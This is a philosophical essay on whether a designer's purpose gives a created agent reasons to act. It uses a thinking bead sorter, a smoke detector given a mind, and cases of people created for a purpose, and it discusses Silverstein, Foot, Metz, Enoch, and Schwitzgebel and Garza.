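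Purposes don't have this power in Gert's own theory either. According to Miller's review of *Brute Rationality*, Gert holds that an act is irrational if it risks significant harm to the agent without a good enough chance of a compensating benefit to someone. The harms are pain, disability, loss of pleasure or freedom, and early death. The benefits are avoiding these harms or gaining pleasure, ability or freedom. Serving a purpose is not on the list, so a defender who uses Gert's distinction has to argue separately for adding it.

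### Whether a justifying reason would be enough

A purpose might make sorting intelligible. If the sorter began sorting and said "this is what I'm for", we would understand it better than we understand Quinn's man who turns on radios for no apparent purpose. But this would be the sorter's motivating reason, which need not count in favour of sorting. Othello's jealousy makes his killing of Desdemona intelligible too, though nothing counts in favour of killing her.

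Even if the purpose had justifying strength, it might not be the kind of normative reason the account was meant to provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree about whether a reason need only justify an act or must also favour it. Suikkanen mentions consent, which can make an otherwise wrong act permissible but can't make it morally required. If you agree to let a friend cut your hair, your friend may do it, but your agreement alone doesn't seem to count in favour of cutting it. If the sorter's purpose works like consent, it permits the sorter to sort but doesn't answer the sorter's question about why it should.

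The defender could instead say that the purpose favours sorting without requiring it. Some theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy give reasons a third kind of weight, which makes one permissible option better than another. For example, you might be required only to send your mother a birthday card, but it would be better to send flowers. On this view, the sorter may idle, but sorting is always the better choice when nothing else is at stake. It still ought to sort for ever, in the sense of "ought" that means the best permissible option. This is easier to accept than a requirement, but it still implies that sorting useless beads is better than leaving them alone, which people deny when they say that the sorter has no reason to sort.

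## Whether a purpose gives a reason or only a standard of good functioning

Even people who think the bead sorter has no reason to sort will usually agree that it is a bad bead sorter. A defender of the purpose-based account can argue that, in agreeing to this, they have already admitted that it has a reason. If the sorter is bad because it leaves the beads alone, then apparently it ought to do better, and if it ought to do better, there must be some reason for it to sort.

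Silverstein gives the most direct reply in *Teleology and Normativity*. He argues that a purpose supplies only a standard of good functioning, which measures how well a thing does what it is for, and that such a standard gives no one reasons.

### From good knives to reasons

The argument first allows that a thing can fail at what it is for. *Constitutivism without Normative Thresholds* (Lindeman 2017) quotes an example from Peter Railton: if you find that a lump of metal has atomic number 82, you have discovered that it isn't gold, not that it is defective gold. Railton used the example to raise a problem for anyone who bases a thing's standards on what makes it the kind of thing it is. If failing the standard puts a thing outside the kind, the kind has no defective members. An intention theory avoids this problem because it counts even a knife made of cotton as a knife. Lindeman points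 out that some kinds don't seem to require even a minimum of quality, since a dreadful spouse is still a spouse.

This step helps the defender, since it allows the creature to be a bead sorter even if it never sorts a bead, but the next step helps less. Anyone who knows what knives are for knows that a good knife cuts well. Foot thought the claim that a good knife cuts well was true simply because of what the words mean. Silverstein agrees, but he thinks this is because "good" here just means "does its job". To call something a bad knife is only to say that it is a knife and doesn't do what knives are for.

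Suppose you make knives for a living. A cotton knife would be a very poor one, but according to Silverstein that fact alone needn't give you a reason to use steel. If you need to cut something, that need gives you a reason to use steel. If you are making a prop for a school play, cotton may be the better choice, even though the knife will still cut badly.

Some philosophers doubt that everything normative comes down to reasons, so Silverstein adds that judgments of this kind don't recommend or condemn anything either. You can call arsenic a very good poison without recommending it. Silverstein greatly enjoys playing tennis with a friend who is the worst player he has ever seen. He also judges that his wife would be a terrible assassin, and doesn't fault her for it.

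The sorter can take the same view of itself. It is a terrible bead sorter, because it doesn't do what the engineer built it for. Anyone who needed sorted beads would have a reason to look for a better one. But the sorter doesn't need sorted beads, so it can accept all of this and go back to the window without making a mistake about what to do.

However, the sorter has a purpose and can act, so neither the knife nor the assassin quite matches it. The cotton knife can't act, so that example is about its maker's reasons, whereas the purpose-based account is about the reasons of the thing itself. Silverstein's wife can act, but nobody made her to be an assassin. So the examples don't establish the conclusion about the sorter without the general claim about the word "good". If a good sorter is only a sorter that does what sorters are for, "good" means the same thing whether or not the sorter can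 think.

Silverstein's argument is also directed only at constitutivists, who hope to derive reasons from facts about functions or aims without assuming any normative principle. A purpose-based theorist needn't share that ambition. They can treat the schema as a basic normative principle, much as other people treat the claim that suffering gives us reasons to relieve it, and agree that it doesn't follow from the meaning of "good". Silverstein hasn't refuted that principle, but he has removed what looked like the easiest argument for it, the inference from "it is a bad sorter" to "it ought to sort".

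A defender could restore the inference by adding that everything ought to be a good member of its kind. Hlobil and Nieswandt, in *Foot without Achilles’ Heel*, argue that Foot's ethics contains no obligation to be a good human being, although readers often assume that she starts from one and derives our other obligations from it. If they are right, the defender needs a principle that even Foot did not rely on.

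### What people mean when they say that a machine ought to work

People say that machines ought to do things, and they seem to mean it literally. *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted* (Vaesen, 2006) defends the view that such claims are normative. If you say that a dropped pen ought to fall, you are only making a prediction, and you wouldn't call it a bad pen if it floated. But when you say that a pen ought to release ink, you are judging it by what it is for.

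You can say that a car ought to start even when you expect that it won't, for example when you come back to find the headlights still on and very dim. This counts against a sceptic who says that the "ought" is only a prediction. We can also criticise a car without criticising its manufacturer. A car that won't start because it is very old is a poor means of transport, even though its manufacturer did nothing wrong.

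Silverstein can accept all of this. He allows that "normative" has a legitimate sense broad enough to cover Thomson's claim that a toaster ought to toast bread. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *Authoritative Normativity*, draw a distinction like Singh's, between authoritative norms and merely generic ones, such as the rules of a social club. A club may forbid brown shoes at dinner without giving you any reason to care. The "ought" in "the car ought to start" and the "should" in "a detector with a dead battery should be sounding" could be generic in this way.

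Vaesen thinks it matters little whether claims about what artefacts ought to do are genuinely normative, because they help us make sense of engineering either way. That is reasonable for cars, which never have to decide what to do, but the sorter does, and it can't work out from a generic "ought" whether anything favours sorting.

### Whether aims do better than functions

Even an agent's own aims may fail to give it reasons, so the external origin of functions may not be the only problem with them. Silverstein makes this criticism of Velleman and Katsafanas, who base reasons on aims that every agent has. If you aim to throw a crumpled piece of paper into a bin, you succeed if it lands in the bin and fail if it lands on the floor. That follows from what "success" means, but it doesn't show that you had any reason to throw the paper.

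Velleman replies that an aim sets a criterion of success, which yields a criterion of correctness. Silverstein objects that the second step moves from a description to a norm, and that Velleman treats it as if it were as easy as the first. Katsafanas describes a chess player who wants to enjoy the game as well as win it, and who may therefore have reason to prefer a fascinating move to a safe one. Silverstein again asks how the aims produce the reason. Katsafanas's principle that you should strive to fulfil your ends would connect the two, but constitutivists can't start from a normative principle if they want to explain where norms come from.

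The criticism therefore doesn't depend on the sorter's indifference. If it aimed to sort, it would fail by its own standard whenever it left a tray mixed, but whether it had a reason to sort would be a separate question, as it was for Quinn's man with the radios.

### Reasons as considerations in successful reasoning

Silverstein nevertheless thinks that one aim has a special connection with reasons, because it is the aim of practical reasoning itself. He proposes that reasons for action are considerations that figure in successful practical reasoning. This is a version of the reasoning view, but it explains good reasoning without normative terms.

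*Reducing Reasons* (Silverstein 2016) develops the account in detail, starting with reasoning about what to believe. Such reasoning is sound when its premises are true, include everything relevant that you know, and either guarantee the conclusion or make it more likely. Concluding that it is raining because you see water falling past the window isn't sound if you also know that the sky is clear and somebody is washing the windows above yours. We can describe all of this in terms of truth and probability, without mentioning what anyone ought to believe.

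Practical reasoning needs an aim as well. "Working out what to do" is too thin, just as a game must have some object besides winning, or nothing would count as winning it. Silverstein uses Jeremy Bentham's hedonism as an illustration. Suppose practical reasoning aims at finding the most pleasurable act. Then Oprah Winfrey's recommendation of a book is a reason to choose it if the recommendation is evidence that the book will give you more pleasure than the others. If A is whatever practical reasoning really aims at, the proposal is roughly this:

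> A fact is a reason for an agent to do something if and only if it is evidence that doing it would best achieve A.

The stronger the evidence, the weightier the reason.

If practical reasoning aims at pleasure, the sorter has no reason to move a crimson bead from among the blue ones, since the example stipulates that sorting brings the sorter no pleasure. Other aims will probably give the same result unless they mention purposes. Someone who thinks purposes give reasons might therefore suggest that practical reasoning aims at fulfilling one's purpose. The engineer's plan would then be excellent evidence about what the sorter should do.

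But Silverstein holds that reasoning has an aim only if the aim operates in the mechanisms that control the reasoning. If the sorter's deliberation tended towards fulfilling its purpose, the sorter would have a desire in the broad sense, which the example rules out. The defender would have to say that a creature without this desire can't reason about what to do. That is hard to believe, because many people who don't think they have a purpose can still decide what to eat.

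The proposal also clarifies the sorter's question. Silverstein argues in *Ethics and Practical Reasoning* that ethical reasoning is reasoning about sound practical reasoning. When the sorter asks why it should sort, it is asking for a premise from which it could soundly reason to sorting. The premise that the engineer planned for it to sort is true, but it doesn't support that conclusion.

A familiar objection to such accounts, from G. E. Moore, is that someone could agree that an act would best achieve A and still ask whether anything favours doing it. Silverstein thinks this objection has much less force against his account than against others, because reasons are so closely tied to reasoning. Parfit, who thought that nobody can explain "counts in favour of" in other terms, would not have been satisfied with this reply. But one can accept Silverstein's point about knives without accepting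 his theory of reasons.

Like other versions of the reasoning view, the proposal conflicts with Watkins's claim that there are reasons for smoke detectors to sound. Silverstein can reply that a silent detector fails to do what it is for, and that people who say there was a reason for it to sound are describing that failure too strongly. The detector's behaviour could not show which of them is right. But if Watkins is right, the defender has a better argument than any that relies on the word "good".

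### Adding a mind to a smoke detector

Return to the smoke detector in the derelict house, and suppose that there is a reason for it to sound but the wire to its siren has come loose. (A working detector is disposed to sound, whereas the sorter isn't disposed to sort, so a broken one makes a fairer comparison.) An engineer now improves the detector in stages:

1. **Perception.** It can tell smoke from steam and follow the smoke from room to room.
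2. **Belief.** It can represent the fact that the kitchen is on fire, remember earlier fires and draw conclusions. The engineer also gives it a switch that works the siren, but nothing that inclines it to use the switch.
3. **Reflection.** It can ask what it should do, and why.

The engineer intends it to be a smoke detector throughout. The result closely resembles the sorter. If there is no reason for it to sound, the reason must have disappeared along the way.

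The small size of the steps proves little. A man who loses his hair one strand at a time ends up bald, although no single hair made the difference. The argument is more persuasive as a challenge to explain why having a mind would remove a reason, since each stage gives the machine a new ability and leaves its purpose unchanged.

The third stage also combines two abilities that Silverstein distinguishes in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*: deliberating and acting on the result, and responding to reasons as reasons. Many philosophers think these are closely connected, but we can at least try to imagine a machine that weighs sounding now against sounding later and never asks whether anything justifies either. Anyone who thinks reflection removes the reason should be able to say which ability removes it.

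The defender answers that the reason never disappears. Daniel Dennett's view of evolution offers some support. Rouse, in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, describes it as the view that organisms have reasons for what they do even if they can't represent those reasons. Creatures that later became able to reflect could discover reasons that had been there all along. But Dennett bases this on natural selection, in which organisms reproduce and sustain their lineages, so it fits the flytrap much better than a detector or the bead sorter.

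The obvious objection to this answer is that it gives the sorter a reason to sort. Idling would then be a mistake whenever nothing else is at stake, unless the reason can only justify sorting and not require it. The objection is stronger for harmful devices. A landmine's purpose is to explode under whoever steps on it. If a purpose is enough to give a reason, there is a reason for the mine to explode under a child, and this reason remains when the engineer gives the mine a mind. The thinking mine would have far better reasons not to explode, but it is hard to believe that it would have any reason to explode.

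A second possibility is that the purpose only ever gave a standard of good functioning. The detector with the loose wire was a bad detector, and the thinking machine is still a bad detector, so nothing has disappeared. But the machine can now have reasons, and whether it has a reason to sound depends on facts other than its purpose, such as whether somebody is asleep upstairs.

People who give this answer have to explain why a thing needs a mind to have reasons, and they can use existing principles to do so. Robertson, in *Reasons and Practical Possibility*, points out that many internalists and externalists accept that you have a reason to do something only if you can act for that reason. Paakkunainen (2017), in *Can There Be Government House Reasons for Action?*, argues that reasons are considerations that good, well-informed deliberation takes into account. Schmidt (2020), in *Where reasons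 and reasoning come apart*, describes it as widely accepted that reasons must be able to guide agents towards the responses those reasons favour. Smoke can't guide a smoke detector in this sense, even though it sets the detector off.

The drawback is that we have to give up the claim that there are reasons for detectors and flytraps to do things. Watkins could reply that these principles are about the reasons agents have, and presuppose that nothing else can have any. Because of that presupposition, they aren't independent evidence against him. But giving up the claim seems acceptable, since we can still call a flytrap defective if it never closes. *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu* argues that Foot and others greatly exaggerate what our use of such words for plants shows about ethics.

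We would also have to say where in the series reasons begin. Dogs and small children seem to have reasons, so reasons probably begin before full reflection, and there may be no exact point where they do. This is less awkward than a reason that disappears, because it isn't surprising that a creature gains reasons as it becomes able to respond to them.

A compromise is that there was a reason for the simple detector to sound, but that reflection gives the machine ends of its own, which replace the designer's. This fits both Watkins's judgment about detectors and most people's judgment about the sorter. It also explains why a mind would matter, since the only ends available to a thing that can't set its own are the ones somebody else has for it.

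New ends usually add to our reasons rather than replace them, which counts against the compromise. If you take up the cello, you still have a reason to feed the cat. The compromise also makes the sorter's reason come and go oddly. In the first minute after the engineer switches it on, the sorter hasn't noticed the window and has no ends of its own, so the compromise implies that it has a reason to sort. It would lose that reason on becoming interested in a cloud, and regain it if it lost interest in the weather.

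One could avoid this by saying that the mere ability to set ends cancels the designer's purpose, but then one must explain how an ability the sorter hasn't used can do that. A reflective creature's own ends also can't be the only source of its reasons, because the sorter would then have no reason to help the choking visitor.

The view that a purpose only ever gives a standard of good functioning seems the easiest to accept. We have to reword some of what we say about detectors and plants, but we don't have to believe that the thinking mine has some reason to explode, or that a cloud can remove a reason.

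### Bead sorter and rational agent

Just as the thinking detector is still a detector, the sorter is both a bead sorter and a rational agent. It does badly as a bead sorter and apparently well as a rational agent. Thomson's rule that the wider kind takes priority favours the standard for agents, but it would be good to know why that standard bears on reasons when the standard for bead sorters doesn't.

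Kieran Setiya, who ultimately rejects constitutivism, sets out one possible explanation, which Silverstein discusses. When a kind of thing is defined by its function, a good member of that kind performs the function well. Suppose agency has such a function, and that being practically rational is being good as an agent. Then, because being unmoved by a reason is a defect of rationality, a fact can't be a reason for you if you could be indifferent to it and still be a perfectly good agent.

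The sorter could apparently be an excellent agent without caring at all about a crimson bead among the blue ones, so by this test the bead gives it no reason. Such indifference would keep it from being an excellent bead sorter, but we have no similar grounds for thinking that practical rationality consists in sorting beads well.

Silverstein points out that the explanation depends on identifying rationality with being good as an agent, and that this is a substantial theory of rationality. Without some such theory, the sorter could dismiss "you are a bad agent" just as it dismisses "you are a bad bead sorter". But to consider whether a standard matters, the sorter has to reason about what to do, which is already part of being an agent. It can stop sorting while it considers the question, but it can't stop being an agent. This makes the standard for agents harder to escape, but as Singh's criticism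 of constitutivism suggests, it doesn't by itself show that the standard has authority.

Perhaps no standard that comes from a thing's kind settles what it ought to do. *Authoritatively Normative Concepts* discusses someone who believes that morality requires one thing and prudence another, and who still agonises over what they ought to do. They can't be asking what morality or prudence requires, because they think they already know. The sorter could know what a good bead sorter would do and what a good agent might do, and still wonder what it ought to do. On this view, it is asking what authoritative norms require, and each standard needs some further claim to authority.

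There may be no single answer. In *Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, McPherson and Plunkett (2024) take seriously the possibility that several notions of authoritative normativity are equally good but pick out deeply conflicting norms. If so, some hard choices between morality and self-interest might remain unsettled. But this gives little support to the purpose-based account, because neither morality nor self-interest requires the sorter to sort useless beads. A notion of authority that included the bead-sorting standard would have to be a serious rival to the others, and so far that standard looks more like the club's rule about shoes.

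A defender might say that there is no conflict, since a good agent is free to sort beads, and that it is better to be both a good agent and a good bead sorter than only a good agent. But this assumes that being a good bead sorter is worth something. The creature would be a better doorstop if it stayed put, and the defender still hasn't explained why being made for a task should give it a reason when being used for one doesn't.

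## What other created beings and assigned roles suggest

Being made for a task might matter because makers have a claim on what they make. Many religious people think God's purposes for us settle how we should live, and parents sometimes have a child with a particular role in mind. If such plans give people a reason to follow them, we should be less confident that the bead sorter has no reason to sort. But any reason these people have could also come from something else, such as the value of the task, a request or a debt.

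### People made for a purpose

In a 1945 lecture, Jean-Paul Sartre compared the traditional God to a craftsman making a paper-knife. The craftsman knows what the knife is for before making it, and God would likewise have made human beings to fit a prior idea of them. Sartre didn't believe in God, so he thought we have no preordained tasks and decide our purpose for ourselves, as Bering (2010) explains in *The nonexistent purpose of people*.

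This might suggest that such tasks would bind us if God had made us for them. The sorter gives some grounds to doubt that. It is like a paper-knife that can think and knows who made it and why, yet it seems as free to choose its own pursuits as Sartre thought we are. Sartre said at the end of the lecture that even God's existence would make no difference.

Kurt Baier had a different complaint, that assigning a person a purpose is degrading. He imagined asking a man in a servant's uniform at a garden party, "What are you for?" The question insults the man because it treats him as a gadget or a slave, whose own aims count for little. Baier thought a God who made us for a task would treat us the same way.

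Someone can degrade you and still leave you with a reason to do what they want. If a doctor treats you like a dog while ordering you to take your medicine, you still have a reason to take it. But Baier's example raises the worry that people who deny that the sorter has a reason to sort may only be resenting the engineer on its behalf.

We can test this by considering a purpose assigned without insult. Metz (2000), in *Could God's purpose be the source of life's meaning?*, considers four ways in which a God who assigned us a purpose might be disrespectful. God might threaten us with hell, make us an offer we couldn't refuse, talk down to us, or create us for the wrong reasons. Metz argues that God could avoid all four, for example by simply asking us to live morally. Similarly, a father might tell his adult daughter that he raised her to add another good person to the world, and that he hopes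 she will share this aim. Even if the sorter's engineer were just as courteous, the sorter still wouldn't seem to have a reason to sort, so resentment is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Metz also describes a couple who have a child mainly because they would like a musician in the family, but who never push the child towards music. Metz asks whether it is disrespectful to create someone for such a reason, but the child is also a close human counterpart to the sorter. Suppose she is now thirty, has no interest in music and wouldn't enjoy playing. Her parents no longer mind whether she plays, and nobody else wants to hear her. If she then learned from an old diary why they had her, it would be strange for her to think that she had discovered even a slight reason to take up an instrument.

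In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick imagines that our role in the cosmos is to be food for passing space travellers, who are important and think we taste good. He used the example to show that having a part in a larger plan needn't give our lives the meaning we hoped for. It is less useful for testing whether such a role gives us reasons to act, because being eaten is so bad for us that we might overlook a weak reason in favour of it, and the travellers' hunger seems to count for something too. If they would be just as happy with turnips, the plan would be the only thing in favour of offering ourselves, and it doesn't seem to make the choice even slightly closer.

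*Human nature as God's purpose* (2007) defends the possibility that God could assign us a purpose, but denies that designing us for an end, even one we suit perfectly, is enough to make it our purpose. The end must fit us so closely that, once we had discovered it, nobody would try to make sense of our lives without mentioning it. Sorting beads doesn't fit the sorter this closely, because it explains nothing about the hours the sorter spends at the window. A purpose-based theorist could avoid the objection by adopting this standard, but would have to give up the claim that a designer's intentions are enough to fix a purpose.

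### Meaning in life

Many of these examples come from a debate about what makes life meaningful, which is a different question from what we have reason to do. Metz takes the question about meaning to be what in our lives, apart from bare survival, could be worthy of great esteem. You have a reason to take an aspirin when your head aches, but taking it won't make your life more meaningful.

Metz uses "purpose theory" for the view that a life is meaningful insofar as one fulfils a purpose God has assigned. Having the purpose isn't enough, and most versions require one to fulfil it freely. The theory doesn't imply that God exists, so an atheist could accept it and conclude that life has no meaning. It also leaves open where morality comes from, since God's purpose for us might be to follow moral standards that don't depend on God's will. In that case, a stranger's need could give you a reason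 to help, and God's purpose could explain why a life spent helping strangers is meaningful. You could therefore accept purpose theory without thinking that purposes give us reasons.

Metz's own objection to the theory starts from the question of why only God could make our lives meaningful. Our having a part in a grand scheme doesn't explain this, because creatures that could travel at close to the speed of light might carry out such a scheme without God. Metz thinks the best answer appeals to qualities that only God could have, such as being infinite, unchanging and outside time. But it is hard to see how a being like that could have purposes. Metz tentatively concludes that if only God can give our lives meaning, God can't do so by assigning us a purpose.

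*Human nature as God's purpose* replies that Metz misunderstands the relevant kind of purpose, and that a God outside time could assign one. Even if this is right, it doesn't apply to the engineer, who has none of the qualities that might make God's purposes special.

Sorting useless beads probably wouldn't make the sorter's life meaningful, because a tray of sorted beads isn't worthy of great esteem. If the sorting did make that life meaningful, the task might not be morally neutral.

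### Goodness and authority

A theist can say that the sorter's case has no bearing on God's purposes, because God is perfectly good and knows everything, so whatever God made us for must be worth doing. But then the value of the task can provide the reason, and God's plan would be excellent evidence of that value. Similarly, a good doctor's prescription is evidence that a medicine will help, but the reason to take the medicine is that it will help.

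Other theists appeal to God's authority. According to divine command theory, we have moral obligations because of what God commands. This seems to require an earlier obligation to obey God, which God's commands couldn't have created. Enoch's *Reason-Giving and the Law* describes Mark Schroeder's way around this problem. Defenders of the theory can say that having an obligation to do something simply consists in God's having commanded it, so no earlier obligation is needed.

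A defender of the purpose-based account could make the same move and say that having a reason consists in having a purpose that the act would serve. This would avoid the claim that every agent has a standing reason to do what its maker built it to do. Enoch thinks that God's unique place in the universe makes the claim about commands somewhat plausible, but that the same claim about one person's requests to another would be utterly implausible. It is no more plausible about an engineer's plans. The revised account would also imply that the sorter has no reason to fetch help for the choking visitor, because nobody built it to give first aid. The defender could say that only some reasons consist in purposes, but would then have to explain what makes the others reasons too.

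To test whether God's intention alone would give someone a reason to act, we would have to imagine God creating a person to count the pebbles on a beach, with no command to count them and nothing good about doing so. Many theists would say this is impossible, because a perfectly good God wouldn't create anyone for a pointless task. If they are right, religious examples can't show that an intention is enough, because the tasks in them are always good too.

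### Natural purposes

McDowell's rational wolf has no maker, but its question is much like the sorter's: why should it hunt with the pack if it can idle and still eat? Foot's answer depends on what the wolf means. If it wants to know why idling is a bad way for a wolf to live, we can explain how much the pack depends on its hunters. If it accepts this but asks why it should do what is rational, Foot thought it would be asking for a reason at a point where reasons have to stop, as Voorhoeve (2009) reports in *The Grammar of Goodness*.

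The wolf can reply that it hasn't learned why hunting is rational for it. Levy (2009) argues that Foot's natural goodness is not an adequate foundation for practical rationality. The wolf might well be a bad specimen and still reason perfectly. It may not even be a bad specimen. According to Moral Apologetics' summary of John Hare's *God's Command*, Hare doubts that this question has a definite answer, because whether a trait is adaptive depends on circumstances. For example, a pack with nine hunters and one idler might do very well.

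*The Promise and Limits of Natural Normativity in a Neo-Aristotelian Virtue Ethics* (Clewell, 2011) interprets Foot's "ought" more modestly, comparing it to the claim that you ought to oil a machine. The machine needs oil whatever you want, but this guides your actions only if you want the machine to keep running. On this reading, the facts about wolves can guide a wolf only if it wants to flourish as wolves do. Likewise, facts about what makes a good bead sorter can't guide the sorter, because it doesn't care about being one.

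A natural-law theorist can give the wolf a better answer by pointing to what is good for it. *External Reasons* (2015), a student's paper for a metaethics class, argues that health, lasting friendships and knowledge are objectively good for us and can give us reasons to act whether or not we want them. The wolf similarly needs food, and perhaps the company of other wolves. The sorter gets nothing like this from sorting. The paper also claims that there is something unreasonable about spending all day counting blades of grass, even for someone who enjoys nothing more, and a reader who agreed might advise the sorter to stay at the window.

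Spreading genes is a better test, because it needn't benefit anyone. Natural selection gave us many of our traits because they helped our ancestors leave descendants. If this makes spreading our genes our purpose, the purpose-based schema implies that we have reasons to spread them. Suppose a laboratory offers to copy your genes into harmless bacteria and keep them multiplying in a sealed tank forever. You would lose nothing, and nobody would benefit. Hardly anyone would think they had even a slight reason to accept.

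A defender might answer that natural selection made us to have children, not to fill tanks with DNA. But people who don't want children don't seem to be making a mistake by having none, and neither do parents who stop at two when they could have had more. Reproductive success can also conflict with what we value. In *Is Biology a Normative Science?*, McGinn (2020) imagines a species in which the sickly animals have more young than the healthy ones. He also imagines intelligent animals having fewer young so that they can look after them better. Their intelligence would then reduce their reproductive success, but that would hardly give them a reason to want to be less intelligent.

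Perhaps selection doesn't give whole organisms a purpose. Bering points out that a turkey vulture's bald head is for reaching into carcasses, but turkey vultures aren't on earth to clear up roadkill. If only our parts have purposes, a defender can deny that we have the purpose of spreading our genes. Someone who thinks purposes come only from designers' intentions can also deny it, because natural selection has no intentions. The example is therefore a problem only for people who think a history of selection can give a whole organism a purpose.

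Bering also describes evidence that we see purposes too readily. Asked why mountains exist, seven- and eight-year-olds strongly prefer an answer like "to give animals a place to climb" to one about volcanoes. Adults with Alzheimer's disease who used to know the science show the same preference. Bering suggests that this tendency may be connected to the mistake of thinking that we ought to do what we are made for. If so, people's judgment that the sorter has no reason to sort is slightly more impressive, because they make it despite a bias towards purposes. But this evidence is indirect, since the experiments were about what things are for, not what anyone has reason to do.

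### Debts to a maker

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, discuss the idea that artificial beings owe their makers something for their existence. In their example, you spend $1,000 building a robot that has a mind like a human's and costs $10 a month to maintain. Two years later, you decide you would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription. When the robot objects to your killing it, you call it an ingrate and say it owes its life to you.

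Schwitzgebel and Garza compare a maker who destroys their robot to a couple who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday so that they can afford a boat. The couple point out that he has had eight happy years, and that they would never have had him if they had expected to pay for his upbringing until he was eighteen. In a sense the boy owes them his existence, but this is "not a callable debt", and Schwitzgebel and Garza think the same is true of the robot. They argue that the maker takes on special obligations, much as parents do, including giving the creature a fair chance of a satisfactory life and choosing features that won't doom it to pointless misery.

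The sorter may still owe the engineer something. A debt that doesn't permit a maker to kill might still give the creature a reason to help, and many people think adult children owe their parents something. But a debt to a maker is a reason to do what the maker now needs, which may have nothing to do with what the maker built you for. Suppose the engineer falls ill and needs someone to water the plants. If the sorter is in the engineer's debt, it has a reason to water them, although it wasn't built to garden. It has no such reason to sort the beads, because that wouldn't help the engineer.

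A defender might say that sorting was a condition of the sorter's existence, since the engineer wouldn't have built it for any other purpose. Schwitzgebel and Garza consider a similar argument about a steer that a rancher would never have raised except for its meat. They aren't sure how well it works for animals, but they reject it for artificial beings with minds like ours. The sorter never agreed to this condition, because it didn't exist when the engineer made the plan.

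### Requests and orders

Enoch distinguishes three ways of giving people reasons. You can tell them about a reason they already have. You can change their circumstances so that an existing reason applies, as a grocer does by raising the price of milk, which gives customers a reason to buy less. Or you can make a request. In a genuine request, according to Enoch, the speaker:

- intends to give the hearer a reason, and communicates this intention;
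- intends the hearer to recognise the intention;
- intends the hearer's reason to depend on recognising it.

The third condition matters because people can do what you ask without treating your request as a reason. Suppose a colleague asks you to read a paper, and you read it only because the head of your department overheard and you want to keep her happy. You have done what your colleague asked, but not for the reason your colleague intended.

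The engineer's plan needn't meet any of these conditions. The sorter knows about the plan, but it could have learned of it from old blueprints.

Suppose the engineer had left a note asking the sorter to sort the beads and to treat the request as a reason. The note would meet all three conditions, but for Enoch it would still be only an attempt to give a reason. The attempt succeeds only if the sorter already has a reason to do what the engineer asks. Enoch borrows David Estlund's example of a brutal dictator's young son who orders you to do something. You have a reason to obey because his father will hurt innocent people if you don't, but you have no general reason to do what the boy says. The engineer's note would give the sorter a reason only if the two had something like a friendship, in which requests normally count as reasons.

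On one rival theory, an unspoken wish can give someone else a reason. Weltman (2022) argues in *What Makes Requests Normative?* that a request gives you a reason only by revealing information. If a friend asks for the salt, you learn that your friend wants it, but you had a reason to pass it as soon as your friend wanted it. If this is right, the engineer wouldn't have to say anything to give the sorter a reason. But the reason would come from what the engineer wants now. An engineer who had lost interest in the beads wouldn't give the sorter a reason to sort them, and one who wanted it to hold a door open would give it a reason to do that instead.

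*How Requests Create Reasons* describes another account, on which a request makes a duty you already have more specific. For example, you may have a general duty to help people but be free to choose when, and a request can pick out an occasion. Sorting the beads wouldn't help anyone, so the engineer couldn't make this duty more specific by asking for it. The same paper says that for Raz, a command creates a duty when obeying it makes you respond better to reasons that already apply to you. An experienced climber's order to keep off a loose ledge could do this. But if the sorter has no reason to sort, an order to sort can't help it respond to one.

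### What the cases have in common

In the table below, "intention" means that somebody intends, or once intended, the agent to do the act. The verdicts are the ones readers seem likely to reach from the examples, but no survey has tested them.

| Case | Intention present? | Goodness present? | Authority or request present? | Desire present? | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sorter sorting beads | Yes | No | No | No | No reason |
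| The musical couple's daughter taking up the oboe | Yes | No | No | No | No reason |
| Feeding ourselves to travellers who would be as happy with turnips | Yes | No, and it harms us | No | No | No reason |
| Living as a perfectly good God intends | Yes | Yes | Yes, on many views | Varies | A reason |
| The rational wolf hunting with the pack | No | Yes | No | No | Probably a reason, but disputed |
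| Copying your genes in a sealed tank | No | No | No | No | No reason |
| The sorter watering its sick engineer's plants | No | Yes | No | No | A reason |
| Reading a friend's mediocre draft | Yes | Perhaps a little | Yes | No | A reason |
| Obeying the dictator's son | Yes | Yes, it protects people | A request, but no authority | No | A reason |
| Owen Wingrave joining the army | Yes | Only his family's pride | Doubtful | No | Disputed |

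People don't seem to find a reason when there is an intention but no goodness, authority, request or desire. This supports the claim that a designer's intention isn't enough to give an agent a reason. The daughter's case also suggests that the verdict on the sorter isn't just a prejudice about machines.

An intention might still add to the reasons for an act that is worth doing anyway. Suppose the daughter has a brother whom their parents had with no plan in mind. Both could easily play at a charity concert and would play equally well. She doesn't seem to have more reason to play than he does, but this is only one comparison, and intentions might matter in others.

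The verdicts also provide less support than their number suggests, because they aren't independent. Anyone who already believes that only value, authority and desire can give us reasons will probably agree with all of them. Some of the comparisons are loose as well. God differs from the engineer in almost every way, and the wolf's case doesn't involve a designer.

The daughter is the closest match to the sorter, but her parents only hoped for a musician, whereas the engineer shaped the sorter's fingers for the job. Someone who thinks a designer's intentions give reasons could say that the parents' hope didn't give her a purpose at all. The cases would be more alike if the parents had chosen an embryo with genes for long fingers and perfect pitch. Many people would be more uneasy about that choice, but it is hard to see how it would give the daughter a reason to play.
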